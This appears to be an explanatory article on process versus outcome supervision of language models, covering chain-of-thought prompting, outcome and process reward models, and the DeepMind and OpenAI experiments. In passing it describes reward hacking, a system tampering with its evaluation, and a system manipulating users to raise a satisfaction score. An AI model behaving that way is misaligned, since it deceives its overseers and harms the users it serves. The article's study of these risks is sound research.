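# Process supervision and step-by-step prompting: grading the reasoning of large language models

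## Chains of reasoning, reward models and two ways of grading

Process supervision trains AI systems by giving feedback on every step of their reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. A teacher who checks only the last line of a pupil's sum is supervising the outcome, while one who marks each line of working is supervising the process, which takes much longer. Most research on the two methods concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models can also reason or check their work in steps when a user's prompt tells them to, without additional training.

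### Writing out the steps

A language model can answer a question immediately or write out some working first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this working a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language that leads to the final answer. To elicit it, they put eight solved problems, with the working written out, in the prompt before a new problem. In one of the eight, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the working explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new problem was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples gave only the answers, the model answered 27. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

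Writing out the steps seems to help because it puts intermediate results on the page before the answer depends on them. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. To check whether extra tokens help simply by giving the model more computation, they had models write a row of dots as long as the equation that the problem needed. Accuracy stayed about the same as with direct prompting (asking for the answer alone). They also placed the working after the answer, where it should still help if it works by calling up relevant knowledge, but it did not. Among the models of 2022, only those with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gained from writing out the steps. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with direct prompting. On problems that take a single step, the gain was tiny or negative.

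In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that step-by-step prompting can work without worked examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then fed the resulting chain back with a second cue, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that came next. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set at grade-school level. Using eight worked examples instead gave 48.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy depended on the wording of the cue, with "Let's think" alone reaching 57.5% on MultiArith and "Don't think. Just feel." reaching 18.8%, close to the 17.7% with no cue. On a test of commonsense questions, the step-by-step sentence lowered accuracy slightly,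 from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Today's leading models write long chains without any such cue because their developers train them to. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a model that had learned only to predict text and, without showing it worked examples, rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning inside tags. During training, the model's responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and began to include checks and new attempts, often opening with "wait". Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

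Raschka observes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that such *reasoning models* have become a standard part of new releases. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. It bills for these tokens, but its interface does not display them, and its GPT-6.2 models reject requests to turn the reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, its Claude models may skip the chain on a simple question and write a long one on a hard problem. Anthropic no longer lets developers disable the feature on the recent Claude Fable 5.2. With reasoning models, the old cue "think step by step" has lost much of its purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide written for the earlier models o3 and o4-mini, calls it unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hinder performance.

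### Reward models and their two uses

An answer key is enough to grade a model's solution to a practice problem, but a new problem has no key. A *reward model* can grade the solution instead. It is a second model, usually also a language model, that reads a problem and a proposed solution and outputs a score.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an influential early reward model, which they called a "verifier". They first commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. They trained a *generator*, the model that writes the solutions, on the training problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They labeled a solution "correct" if it reached the correct final answer and "incorrect" otherwise, then trained the verifier to predict these labels. For each test problem, the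 generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

This way of choosing is called *best-of-N*, here with N = 100. It improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. The method also depended on the generator writing out its working. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter generator to give only the answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. More samples helped up to about 400 per problem, then performance began to drop. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a very large pool is likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

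*Majority voting* selects an answer without a grader. The model writes many chains for the same problem, and the most common final answer is chosen. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method under the name self-consistency and found that it beat a single chain on all four language models tested. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another and the right ones match, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time. It also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than essays. Voting is easy to combine with a reward model. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) add up the reward model's scores for all samples that share a final answer and pick the answer with the largest total. Since voting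 needs nothing beyond the samples, a reward model used for selection is only worth having if it beats voting.

The other use of a reward model is in reinforcement learning. The generator writes solutions, the reward model scores each one, and training adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring solutions more likely. These changes are permanent, so the extra computation is needed only during training, whereas best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and requires N solutions for every question.

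The grader's quality matters more in training than in selection. A flawed grader used for selection will occasionally pick a bad solution from the pool, but over thousands of training updates, a generator can drift towards producing whatever the grader wrongly scores highly. Raising the reward this way, without doing the task better, is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek gave it as a reason for not using learned reward models, for either answers or steps, on its reasoning tasks. It checked final answers with fixed rules and ran code against test cases.

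### One score for the solution, or one for each step

Suppose a solution to a problem x has steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each often one line long. The two kinds of grader differ as follows.

- An *outcome reward model* (ORM) takes the whole solution and gives one score, r = ORM(x, s₁ … sₙ), its estimate of the probability that the final answer is right.
- A *process reward model* (PRM) gives a score for every step t from 1 to n, rₜ = PRM(x, s₁ … sₜ), its estimate of the probability that step t is right, given the problem and the steps before it.

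*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form of the step score as rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁ … sₜ)), where f is the network's raw output and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In training, each score is compared with a label, 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The penalty is −log rₜ when the label is 1 and −log(1 − rₜ) when it is 0. Confident mistakes therefore receive large penalties. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a wrong step is about 4.6 if the score is 0.99 and about 0.7 if the score is an undecided 0.5.

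Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiply the scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct.

A small problem shows what each kind of grading detects. A shop buys 5 boxes of 12 pens. It sells 24 pens singly, ties the rest into bundles of 4 and sells each bundle for 3 dollars. How much do the bundles bring in? The answer is 27 dollars, and a generator might write any of the following solutions.

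| | Sound solution | Derailed solution | Lucky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: pens bought | 5 × 12 = 60 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 5 × 12 = 60 |
| Step 2: pens left | 60 − 24 = 36 | 60 − 24 = 36 | 60 − 24 = 32 (wrong) |
| Step 3: bundles | 36 ÷ 4 = 9 | 36 ÷ 4 = 8 (wrong) | 32 ÷ 4 = 9 (wrong) |
| Step 4: income | 9 × 3 = 27 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 9 × 3 = 27 |
| Outcome label | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Process labels | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

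The outcome label is the same for the sound solution and the lucky one. It marks the derailed solution as a failure without showing where it went wrong, although half of the steps are fine. The process labels show where the first error occurs in each of the two faulty solutions.

The final steps are labeled zero, even though 8 × 3 is 24, because Uesato and colleagues label a step by whether *the steps so far* are correct. Everything after the first major mistake therefore counts as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues train only on labels up to and including the first mistake, which avoids the question of how to grade later steps.

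A *trace error* is a wrong step on the way to a right answer, like those in the lucky solution. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had ended in a correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Cobbe and colleagues noted the same problem in their training labels, where a solution with flawed reasoning counts as good if its answer is correct.

Majority voting over the three solutions returns 27, which is correct. But if the user also wants to see the working, a random pick among the solutions that reached 27 shows the lucky one half the time. A good PRM would prevent this by scoring the lucky solution much lower. If the sound solution's four steps score 0.95 each, they multiply to 0.81, while scores of 0.95, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.95 for the lucky solution multiply to about 0.01.

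The difference matters more in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's algorithm takes the rewards of all solutions sampled for one problem, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. With rewards of 1, 0 and 1 for the correctness of the answer, the sound and lucky solutions each get about +0.7 and the derailed one about −1.4. Training would then make the lucky solution's two mistakes more likely and the derailed solution's two correct opening steps less likely. These effects should partly cancel out, but only over many samples, because good steps lead to right answers more often than bad ones do. A habit of reaching right answers through bad reasoning would not cancel out at all.

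ORMs and PRMs differ in the labels their scores are trained to predict. An ORM can also give a score after every step, as in Uesato and colleagues, and the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues did best when it gave one after every token. An ORM's running score estimates the chance of *eventually* reaching the right answer. In the lucky solution, an ideal ORM's score would drop after step 2, since 32 pens should lead to 8 bundles and 24 dollars, and then jump back up after step 3, when a second error makes 27 the likely answer again. An ideal PRM would give both incorrect steps low scores.

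### Three practices that share a vocabulary

People use "step by step" and "process supervision" for three largely unrelated things. Training a grader on step labels produces a process reward model (PRM) and leaves the generator unchanged. Training a generator on step rewards uses reinforcement learning to change the generator itself. Prompting a model to reason or check its work in steps changes no parameters and involves no separate grader.

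OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work by Lightman and colleagues, describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". A reader would naturally take this to mean the model that solves the problems. In the paper, Lightman and colleagues keep that model, the generator, fixed. They do not try to improve it with reinforcement learning, and they use "supervision" only for what the reward model receives. Their evidence is about picking good solutions from a pool. It does not settle whether the same scores would train a better generator, and it has no bearing on whether a model told to check its own work will find its mistakes.

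### Where the idea came from

The case for grading steps began outside arithmetic. In April 2022 Ought, a research organisation working on AI tools for literature review, argued that developers should build AI systems from parts whose roles people understand, and should judge each part by whether it does its own job well. Its slogan was "supervise process, not outcomes". Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares this approach with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

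Ought gave two reasons for supervising the process rather than the outcome. First, some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or choosing policies, produce outcomes far too late to train on, or none at all. Second, where outcome measures exist, a capable enough system may learn to game them by tampering with whatever produces the evaluation instead of doing what the evaluation was meant to measure. A system that earns approval for each understandable step has fewer opportunities to do this.

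Ought acknowledged that process supervision requires someone to first break a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own. It also acknowledged that training a system end to end on a single metric will almost always improve that metric, and that this approach had already displaced more structured designs in computer vision and language processing. Ought described the two approaches as being in a race and did not predict that process supervision would win.

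Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind commented on a draft of the essay. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues cited it in the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with harder problems and far more human labels. Both teams chose mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. That makes for a clean experiment, but mathematics is an odd place to test Ought's first argument, which was about tasks where nobody can check the answer.

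## Human grading of steps: the first two comparisons

In late 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. They used the same 70-billion-parameter language model throughout, but varied how they trained it and how they chose among its solutions. For each version, they measured final-answer error and trace error. *Final-answer error* is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the version got wrong. *Trace error* is the share of its right-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step. They measured trace error separately because a program can easily discard wrong answers, but can't easily detect wrong steps that lead to a right answer.

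### Imitation, answers and step labels

Uesato and colleagues tried two forms of process supervision. In one, they trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. In the other, they had people label the steps of the model's own solutions, then trained a process reward model (PRM) on those labels.

For outcome supervision, Uesato and colleagues gave the model five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise used only final answers to train it. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. They trained it further on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. Researchers call this form of reinforcement learning *expert iteration*. Outcome supervision requires far less human writing, since a final answer takes one to four tokens and a worked solution takes hundreds.

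To collect step labels, the team showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Of 91 applicants, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the team later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. That left 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. All the problems were ones on which majority voting had failed, because the team had a small budget and didn't want to spend it on easy problems. The dataset was too small to train a PRM from scratch, so the team fine-tuned the finished ORM on the step labels.

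The table gives the main results. The ranges in brackets show how far trace error depends on the raters.

| How the generator learned | How its solution was picked | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Rewards for right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
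| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then rewards for right answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Rewards from an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then rewards from an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The kind of feedback barely affected final-answer error. With majority voting, the model that learned from answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and the model that learned by imitation got 22.3% wrong. Uesato and colleagues concluded that supervising final answers is cheaper when only the answer matters.

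Trace error differed much more. In their summary, Uesato and colleagues compare 12.4%, the best result for reinforcement learning on final answers, with 3.8% for their best process-based method. The 12.4% applies only to models that had never learned from human-written working. A model that first learned to imitate such working and was then rewarded for right answers had a trace error of 3.7%. The high error seems to come less from rewarding answers than from doing so without first training the model on good working. One model trained only on answers was told that a man uses 6 face masks a day and asked how many he uses in 2 days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

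The step labels made little difference. When a PRM instead of an ORM graded the imitating model's solutions, final-answer error fell from 14.8% to 14.1%, or about nine test problems. Trace error fell from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two of the 200 solutions that raters checked. When the graders also supplied the rewards for training, the ORM gave slightly lower error on both measures. Most of the advantage of process supervision in this experiment therefore came from imitating human solutions, which involves no grading of steps.

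### How far the raters agreed

Two raters checked each of the 200 solutions per model. The low end of each range counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found a mistake, and the high end counts it if either did. The main figure is the average of the two raters' error rates and falls in the middle of the range. The range is 2.1% to 22.8% for the best model trained on answers alone and 0.5% to 7.1% for the model rewarded by a PRM.

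These ranges overlap because each combines a strict standard with a lenient one. If both raters must agree that a solution is faulty, one model has about four faulty solutions and the other about one. If one rater's complaint is enough, they have about 46 and 14. The same model has more faulty solutions under both standards, although counts as small as four and one are weak evidence.

The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most of the solutions were sound, so two raters who approved nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34. It was 0.915 on the training data, where annotators looked for the first mistake, mostly in solutions with wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually results from a clear mistake, whereas raters can disagree about whether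 the steps to a right answer are flawed. In one of five faulty solutions they printed, the rater had objected to a blank line before the answer, and they would have passed it. A difference of one or two points in trace error therefore means little, but the fall from 12.4% to about 4% probably reflects a real improvement.

### An outcome reward model that learned to check steps

Uesato and colleagues also found that the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels 77% of the time, even though the ORM was trained only on whether final answers were right.

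Timing could explain part of this. If a solution goes wrong in its fifth step, its answer label is already 0 after two good steps, when no grader could know that it will fail. But the pattern also held on the last step, where the two labels differ only for solutions that reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. The ORM tended to give such solutions low scores even though they were labeled correct in its training.

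This is probably because checking a step is easier than solving the whole problem. An ORM would have to work out the answer internally to judge it directly, but it can judge the steps by detecting errors such as 60 − 24 = 32. In arithmetic, bad steps nearly always lead to wrong answers, so a grader that learns to spot bad steps will also predict the answer labels well. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. With yes-or-no questions, for example, many faulty chains would reach the right answer by luck, so the answer labels would be a much weaker guide to whether the steps were correct.

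This finding helps explain an odd result in the table. For the model without imitation, switching from answer-key rewards to ORM rewards cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. The answer key should work at least as well, since an ORM only estimates whether an answer is right. Uesato and colleagues think the ORM's rewards amounted to a rough form of process supervision, though nobody had paid for step labels.

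### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison of graders on a much larger scale. They used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K, and built their large models from a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They taught the generator to write one step per line, and annotators labeled each step in one of three ways.

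- *Positive* means that the step is correct and reasonable.
- *Negative* means that it is incorrect or unreasonable.
- *Neutral* covers ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

The neutral label let the team decide later whether to count such steps as good or bad. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues give five seconds per label as a low estimate. At that rate, the labeling alone would take about 1,100 hours.

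Labels stopped at the first negative step. For a sound solution, the PRM therefore learned what an ORM would learn from a perfect grader, that everything is correct. For a faulty one, it also learned where the first mistake was. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep the comparison simple and partly to limit the annotators' work. Without an answer key, an annotator has to find the first mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so marking its position takes little extra effort.

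The rule leaves a PRM with no labels for steps after a mistake, and current reasoning models often make a mistake, identify it and continue. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tested several PRMs on such reasoning and found that the one trained on PRM800K tended to mark incorrect steps as correct. Two PRMs trained on other data did too, so ending the labels at the first mistake may not be the cause.

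### Choosing which solutions to label

Most of a generator's wrong solutions are obviously wrong, and labeling them does little to improve a good PRM. Lightman and colleagues therefore showed annotators *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current PRM rated highly even though their final answers were wrong. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these. The team retrained the PRM several times during collection and used the newest version to select the next solutions. Researchers call this kind of selection *active learning*.

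Lightman and colleagues used a simulation to measure the benefit of selecting which solutions to label, because paying annotators to label a second, randomly chosen dataset for comparison would have cost too much. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. Of the solutions they then selected for training, 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The finished large PRM labeled the steps in place of people. Comparing trend lines, they estimate that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection, so a given level of accuracy would need less than half the labels.

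The gain was smaller for the largest training set, which used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions per problem and so left little room for selection. Retraining the selecting PRM along the way did not help in the simulation, and the team could not work out why the process was unstable. They had used such retraining to build PRM800K, so the 2.6-fold gain was measured on a simpler procedure than the one used to collect that dataset.

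### The large comparison

Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training data and kept the other 500 for testing. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500, and each grader picked one. The PRM's choice had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, a difference of 29 problems. Majority voting reached 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions, which suggests that the PRM was less likely to choose a solution with a rare but convincing mistake.

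The team also tested the graders on 234 questions from recent American exams, with 100 solutions per question. The questions came from Advanced Placement (AP) science and mathematics exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit, and from the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
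| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The ORM beat simple voting overall, but only because of the AMC questions, which resemble the competition problems it had trained on. It did worse than voting on all three AP exams, whereas the PRM beat voting on every exam. Each group had 45 to 84 questions, so the individual gaps are rough estimates, but they suggest that what the PRM had learned transferred better to unfamiliar material.

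Neither test isolates the effect of step labels, because the two graders were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set held 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, over ten times as many as the PRM's training set, PRM800K. Most of PRM800K consisted of hard cases selected to expose the PRM's mistakes. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would also have been unfair, because most solutions in it have wrong answers. Adding PRM800K to the random samples did not improve the ORM.

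A second difference was that the ORM learned from some false labels, because the answer key passes solutions whose flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer. This is separate from whether a model learns more from one label per step than from one label per solution.

### Repairing the comparison with a model as labeler

To remove both differences, Lightman and colleagues trained small graders on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The small models were pretrained with about 200 times less computing power than the large ones. Human labels for so many solutions would have been too expensive, so the team used the large PRM to label them. They compared three kinds of label.

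| Grader | Label for each solution | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | One per step, up to the first mistake | Large PRM |
| ORM | One for the whole solution | Large PRM |
| ORM | One for the whole solution | Answer key |

The small PRM did best at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The ORM with labels from the large PRM came second. It beat the ORM that used the answer key, which shows the harm done by solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The small PRM and the second-place ORM learned from the same solutions, with labels from the same source, so the gap between them shows what step labels add.

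Lightman and colleagues consider the second ORM the fairer comparison, because lucky solutions may be unusually common in MATH, but they leave the choice to the reader. The PRM outperforms both ORMs. Davidson and colleagues put its advantage at about 8 percentage points and estimate that an ORM would need a model trained with roughly eight times as much computing power to match it. The compute estimate is rough because it comes from a line drawn between one small model and one large one.

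Replacing human graders with a large PRM limits what the experiment can show, because the PRM applies the same standard to every step, while people get tired and disagree. Its judgments may also be easier than human ones for a small model of the same design to imitate. The experiment shows that models learn more from clean step labels than from clean solution labels, but the advantage might be smaller with human labels.

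### Why the two results differ

DeepMind found almost no difference between the two graders, while OpenAI found a clear difference. The two experiments used different models, problems and numbers of labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of labels. In their small-scale results, a PRM trained on few labeled solutions performs about as well as an ORM trained on many, which is the comparison DeepMind had made.

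The details of DeepMind's experiment support this explanation. Its ORM could learn from about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of some 7,100 training problems. Its PRM was a copy of that ORM, trained further on another 1,560 solutions. Because the two graders shared so much training, their choices were unlikely to differ much.

Later work suggests that the number of labels is not the only factor. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) built its graders from Llemma, an open model specialised in mathematics, and trained the PRM on the easier problems in PRM800K. The PRM still had many more labels than DeepMind's, but it picked answers only about as well as an ORM did, with a slight lead on hard problems.

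A mismatch between the labels and the generator could explain this. PRM800K contains mistakes made by GPT-4, and other models make different ones. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) gives this as one reason a PRM trained on PRM800K did worse on solutions by Meta's LLaMA models than a PRM trained on those models' own solutions. The second PRM also had four times as much data, so the two causes are hard to separate. That PRM beat an ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions, as in OpenAI's experiment. A PRM therefore seems to need many labels, preferably on the kind of mistakes it will have to catch.

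### Is credit assignment the reason?

Lightman and colleagues also suggest that step labels work better because they show where a solution went wrong. Without them, an ORM has to infer from many solutions which step caused each failure, which researchers call the *credit-assignment* problem. This should be most difficult on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and one more "incorrect" label adds little information.

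The best evidence for this is the small-scale comparison, in which one PRM and one ORM were trained on the same solutions, graded by the same labeler. The main difference was that the ORM's labels didn't give the position of the mistake, and the ORM did worse.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tests this more directly. The ORM classified 64.3% of steps correctly and the PRM 80.4%, on a set where half the steps were correct and guessing would score 50%. The ORM had learned something about where mistakes occur, but much less than the PRM. DeepMind's ORM reached 85% agreement on simple arithmetic, so it had apparently solved most of the credit-assignment problem without step labels. That would also help explain why adding them helped so little there.

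The PRM was better than the ORM at grading steps, but worse at judging whether a whole solution had the right answer, scoring 63.5% against the ORM's 71.7%. A grader trained on both kinds of label scored 79.8% on steps and 74.4% on answers, so the two kinds seem to carry partly different information.

Mathematical results on credit assignment seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for a chain of n steps with no redundant ones, learning from answers takes about n / ln n times as many examples as learning from steps. That ratio is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

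Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that the difference need not be fundamental. They assume that each step earns a hidden reward and that the learner sees only the total R for a solution. The learner can then look for the step rewards r that best fit the totals, by minimising

Σ (r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_H) − R)²

over all solutions in the data, where H is the number of steps. If steps A and B together earn 2, while A and C earn 1, then B must be worth 1 more than C, although nobody graded either of them. Jia and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to

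H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of solutions, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures how well the data cover the steps the trained model will later take. Learning from totals is thus no harder than learning from steps "up to polynomial factors" in H, and Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms used.

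The two results are compatible, because a polynomial factor can be large. Under this bound, keeping the error constant could take a number of solutions that grows with H³, which is more than enough to allow for a 6.7-fold difference at 20 steps. The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. It helps most when different solutions pass through the same situations, as different chess games can reach the same position. If the situation is all the text written so far, two solutions never share a situation again after they diverge, so good coverage requires data on almost every complete solution the model might write.

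Results also change when the model gathers its own data during training instead of learning from a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some problems of this kind need exponentially more data with outcome feedback than with step feedback. Credit assignment remains a good explanation of OpenAI's result, but the theory does not show that it must produce a large gap between the two kinds of feedback on ordinary mathematics problems.

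### Limits of the two experiments and their benchmarks today

Both teams studied only mathematics, and Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome supervision to differ more in other domains. Their example was a system rewarded for user satisfaction, which could raise its score by manipulating users. OpenAI called its result a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performed better, but added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

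Even within mathematics, a PRM can lose accuracy on unfamiliar problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a later PRM's scores tracked correctness more closely on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of its training problems, than on other test sets. DeepMind's models, trained on GSM8K, got 63% to 68% of the simplest MATH problems wrong, whichever kind of supervision they received.

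Some MATH problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training data, since people discuss them online. Lightman and colleagues removed the copies they could find from their additional mathematics data but could not rule out reworded versions. They argue that any contamination would have helped all three methods about equally. The exam results support this, because the PRM still came first on questions that appeared after the model's initial training data had been collected.

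In the OpenAI experiment, Lightman and colleagues judged each chosen solution by its final answer, so they did not measure how often the PRM's choices contained trace errors. DeepMind did measure this, but with far fewer step labels. Because OpenAI did not train the generator, only DeepMind's experiment provided evidence on how step rewards affect the model that writes the solutions.

Neither benchmark is much help in answering these questions now. The 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside became a standard test called MATH-500. The top score in Vals AI's public ranking, *MATH 500*, was 96.4% as of January 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on it because the scores no longer distinguish them. Public models also exceed 95% on competition problems up to level 5 of a difficulty scale compiled by Epoch AI, which includes most AMC questions. When a generator is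 right that often, even a perfect grader could raise the score by only a few points. Repeating the 2023 comparison would therefore require harder problems, which are also harder for people to label.

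## Labelling steps without human graders

Human step labels suit the generator whose mistakes they record, so a new generator or subject may need another round of labeling. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation costs more as reasoning grows longer. Once tasks approach expert difficulty, evaluators may also need a model's help to find errors. Researchers have tried replacing human graders with repeated sampling, a second language model, a model's own token probabilities or logic software.

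### Finishing a partial solution many times

The method in *Math-Shepherd* needs only problems with known answers. A program cuts a solution off after step t and has a model, the *completer*, finish it N times. Each attempt is called a *rollout*. The program then compares the final answers a₁, …, a_N with the known answer a* and labels the step in one of two ways.

- *Hard label*: y = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise.
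- *Soft label*: y = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N.

The lucky solution to the pen problem reached the right answer, 27 dollars, through two mistakes. Suppose the completer runs eight rollouts after each step, with these results.

| Last step before the cut | Rollouts reaching 27 | Soft label | Hard label | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 − 24 = 32 (wrong) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
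| 32 ÷ 4 = 9 (wrong) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 × 3 = 27 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the second step, most rollouts go from 32 pens to 8 bundles and 24 dollars, but in one the completer redoes the subtraction and reaches the correct answer, which is enough for a hard label of 1. After the third step, the completer only has to multiply 9 by 3, so nearly every rollout succeeds. All four steps therefore get a hard label of 1, and only the first of the two mistakes gets a low soft label.

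Rollouts can also mislabel a correct step if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. If the completer has a 5% chance of finishing correctly from a correct step, all eight rollouts will fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the step will get a hard label of 0. More rollouts make this less likely, but they also give the completer more chances to recover from a wrong step. If it recovers 5% of the time, the wrong step gets a label of 1 19% of the time with four rollouts and 34% of the time with eight.

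*Math-Shepherd* found this trade-off when it compared automatic labels with human ones on 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts, 86% of the hard labels were right. Hard labels became less accurate as rollouts were added, which the paper attributes to wrong steps passing, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. The paper still used hard labels, with eight rollouts, because they were simpler to train on and the resulting graders performed about equally well. Labels were much worse when the completer had not trained on the problems. The 86% also comes from grade-school arithmetic, where a completer seldom gets stuck after a sound step.

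### Finding the first error by halving

Eight rollouts for each of ten steps come to 80 extra completions per solution. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce this number with a method called OmegaPRM. Like Lightman and colleagues, they need labels only up to the first mistake, so they use binary search to find it.

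Suppose that the seventh of eight steps is the first wrong one. The program runs eight rollouts from the end of step 4, and two reach the right answer, so it treats steps 1 to 4 as correct and checks a later step. Four rollouts succeed from the end of step 6, so it checks step 7. None succeed from there, so it marks step 7 as the first error. This takes 24 rollouts, whereas checking every step would take 64. In general, a solution with M steps needs about k × log₂ M rollouts instead of k × M, where k is the number run at each check.

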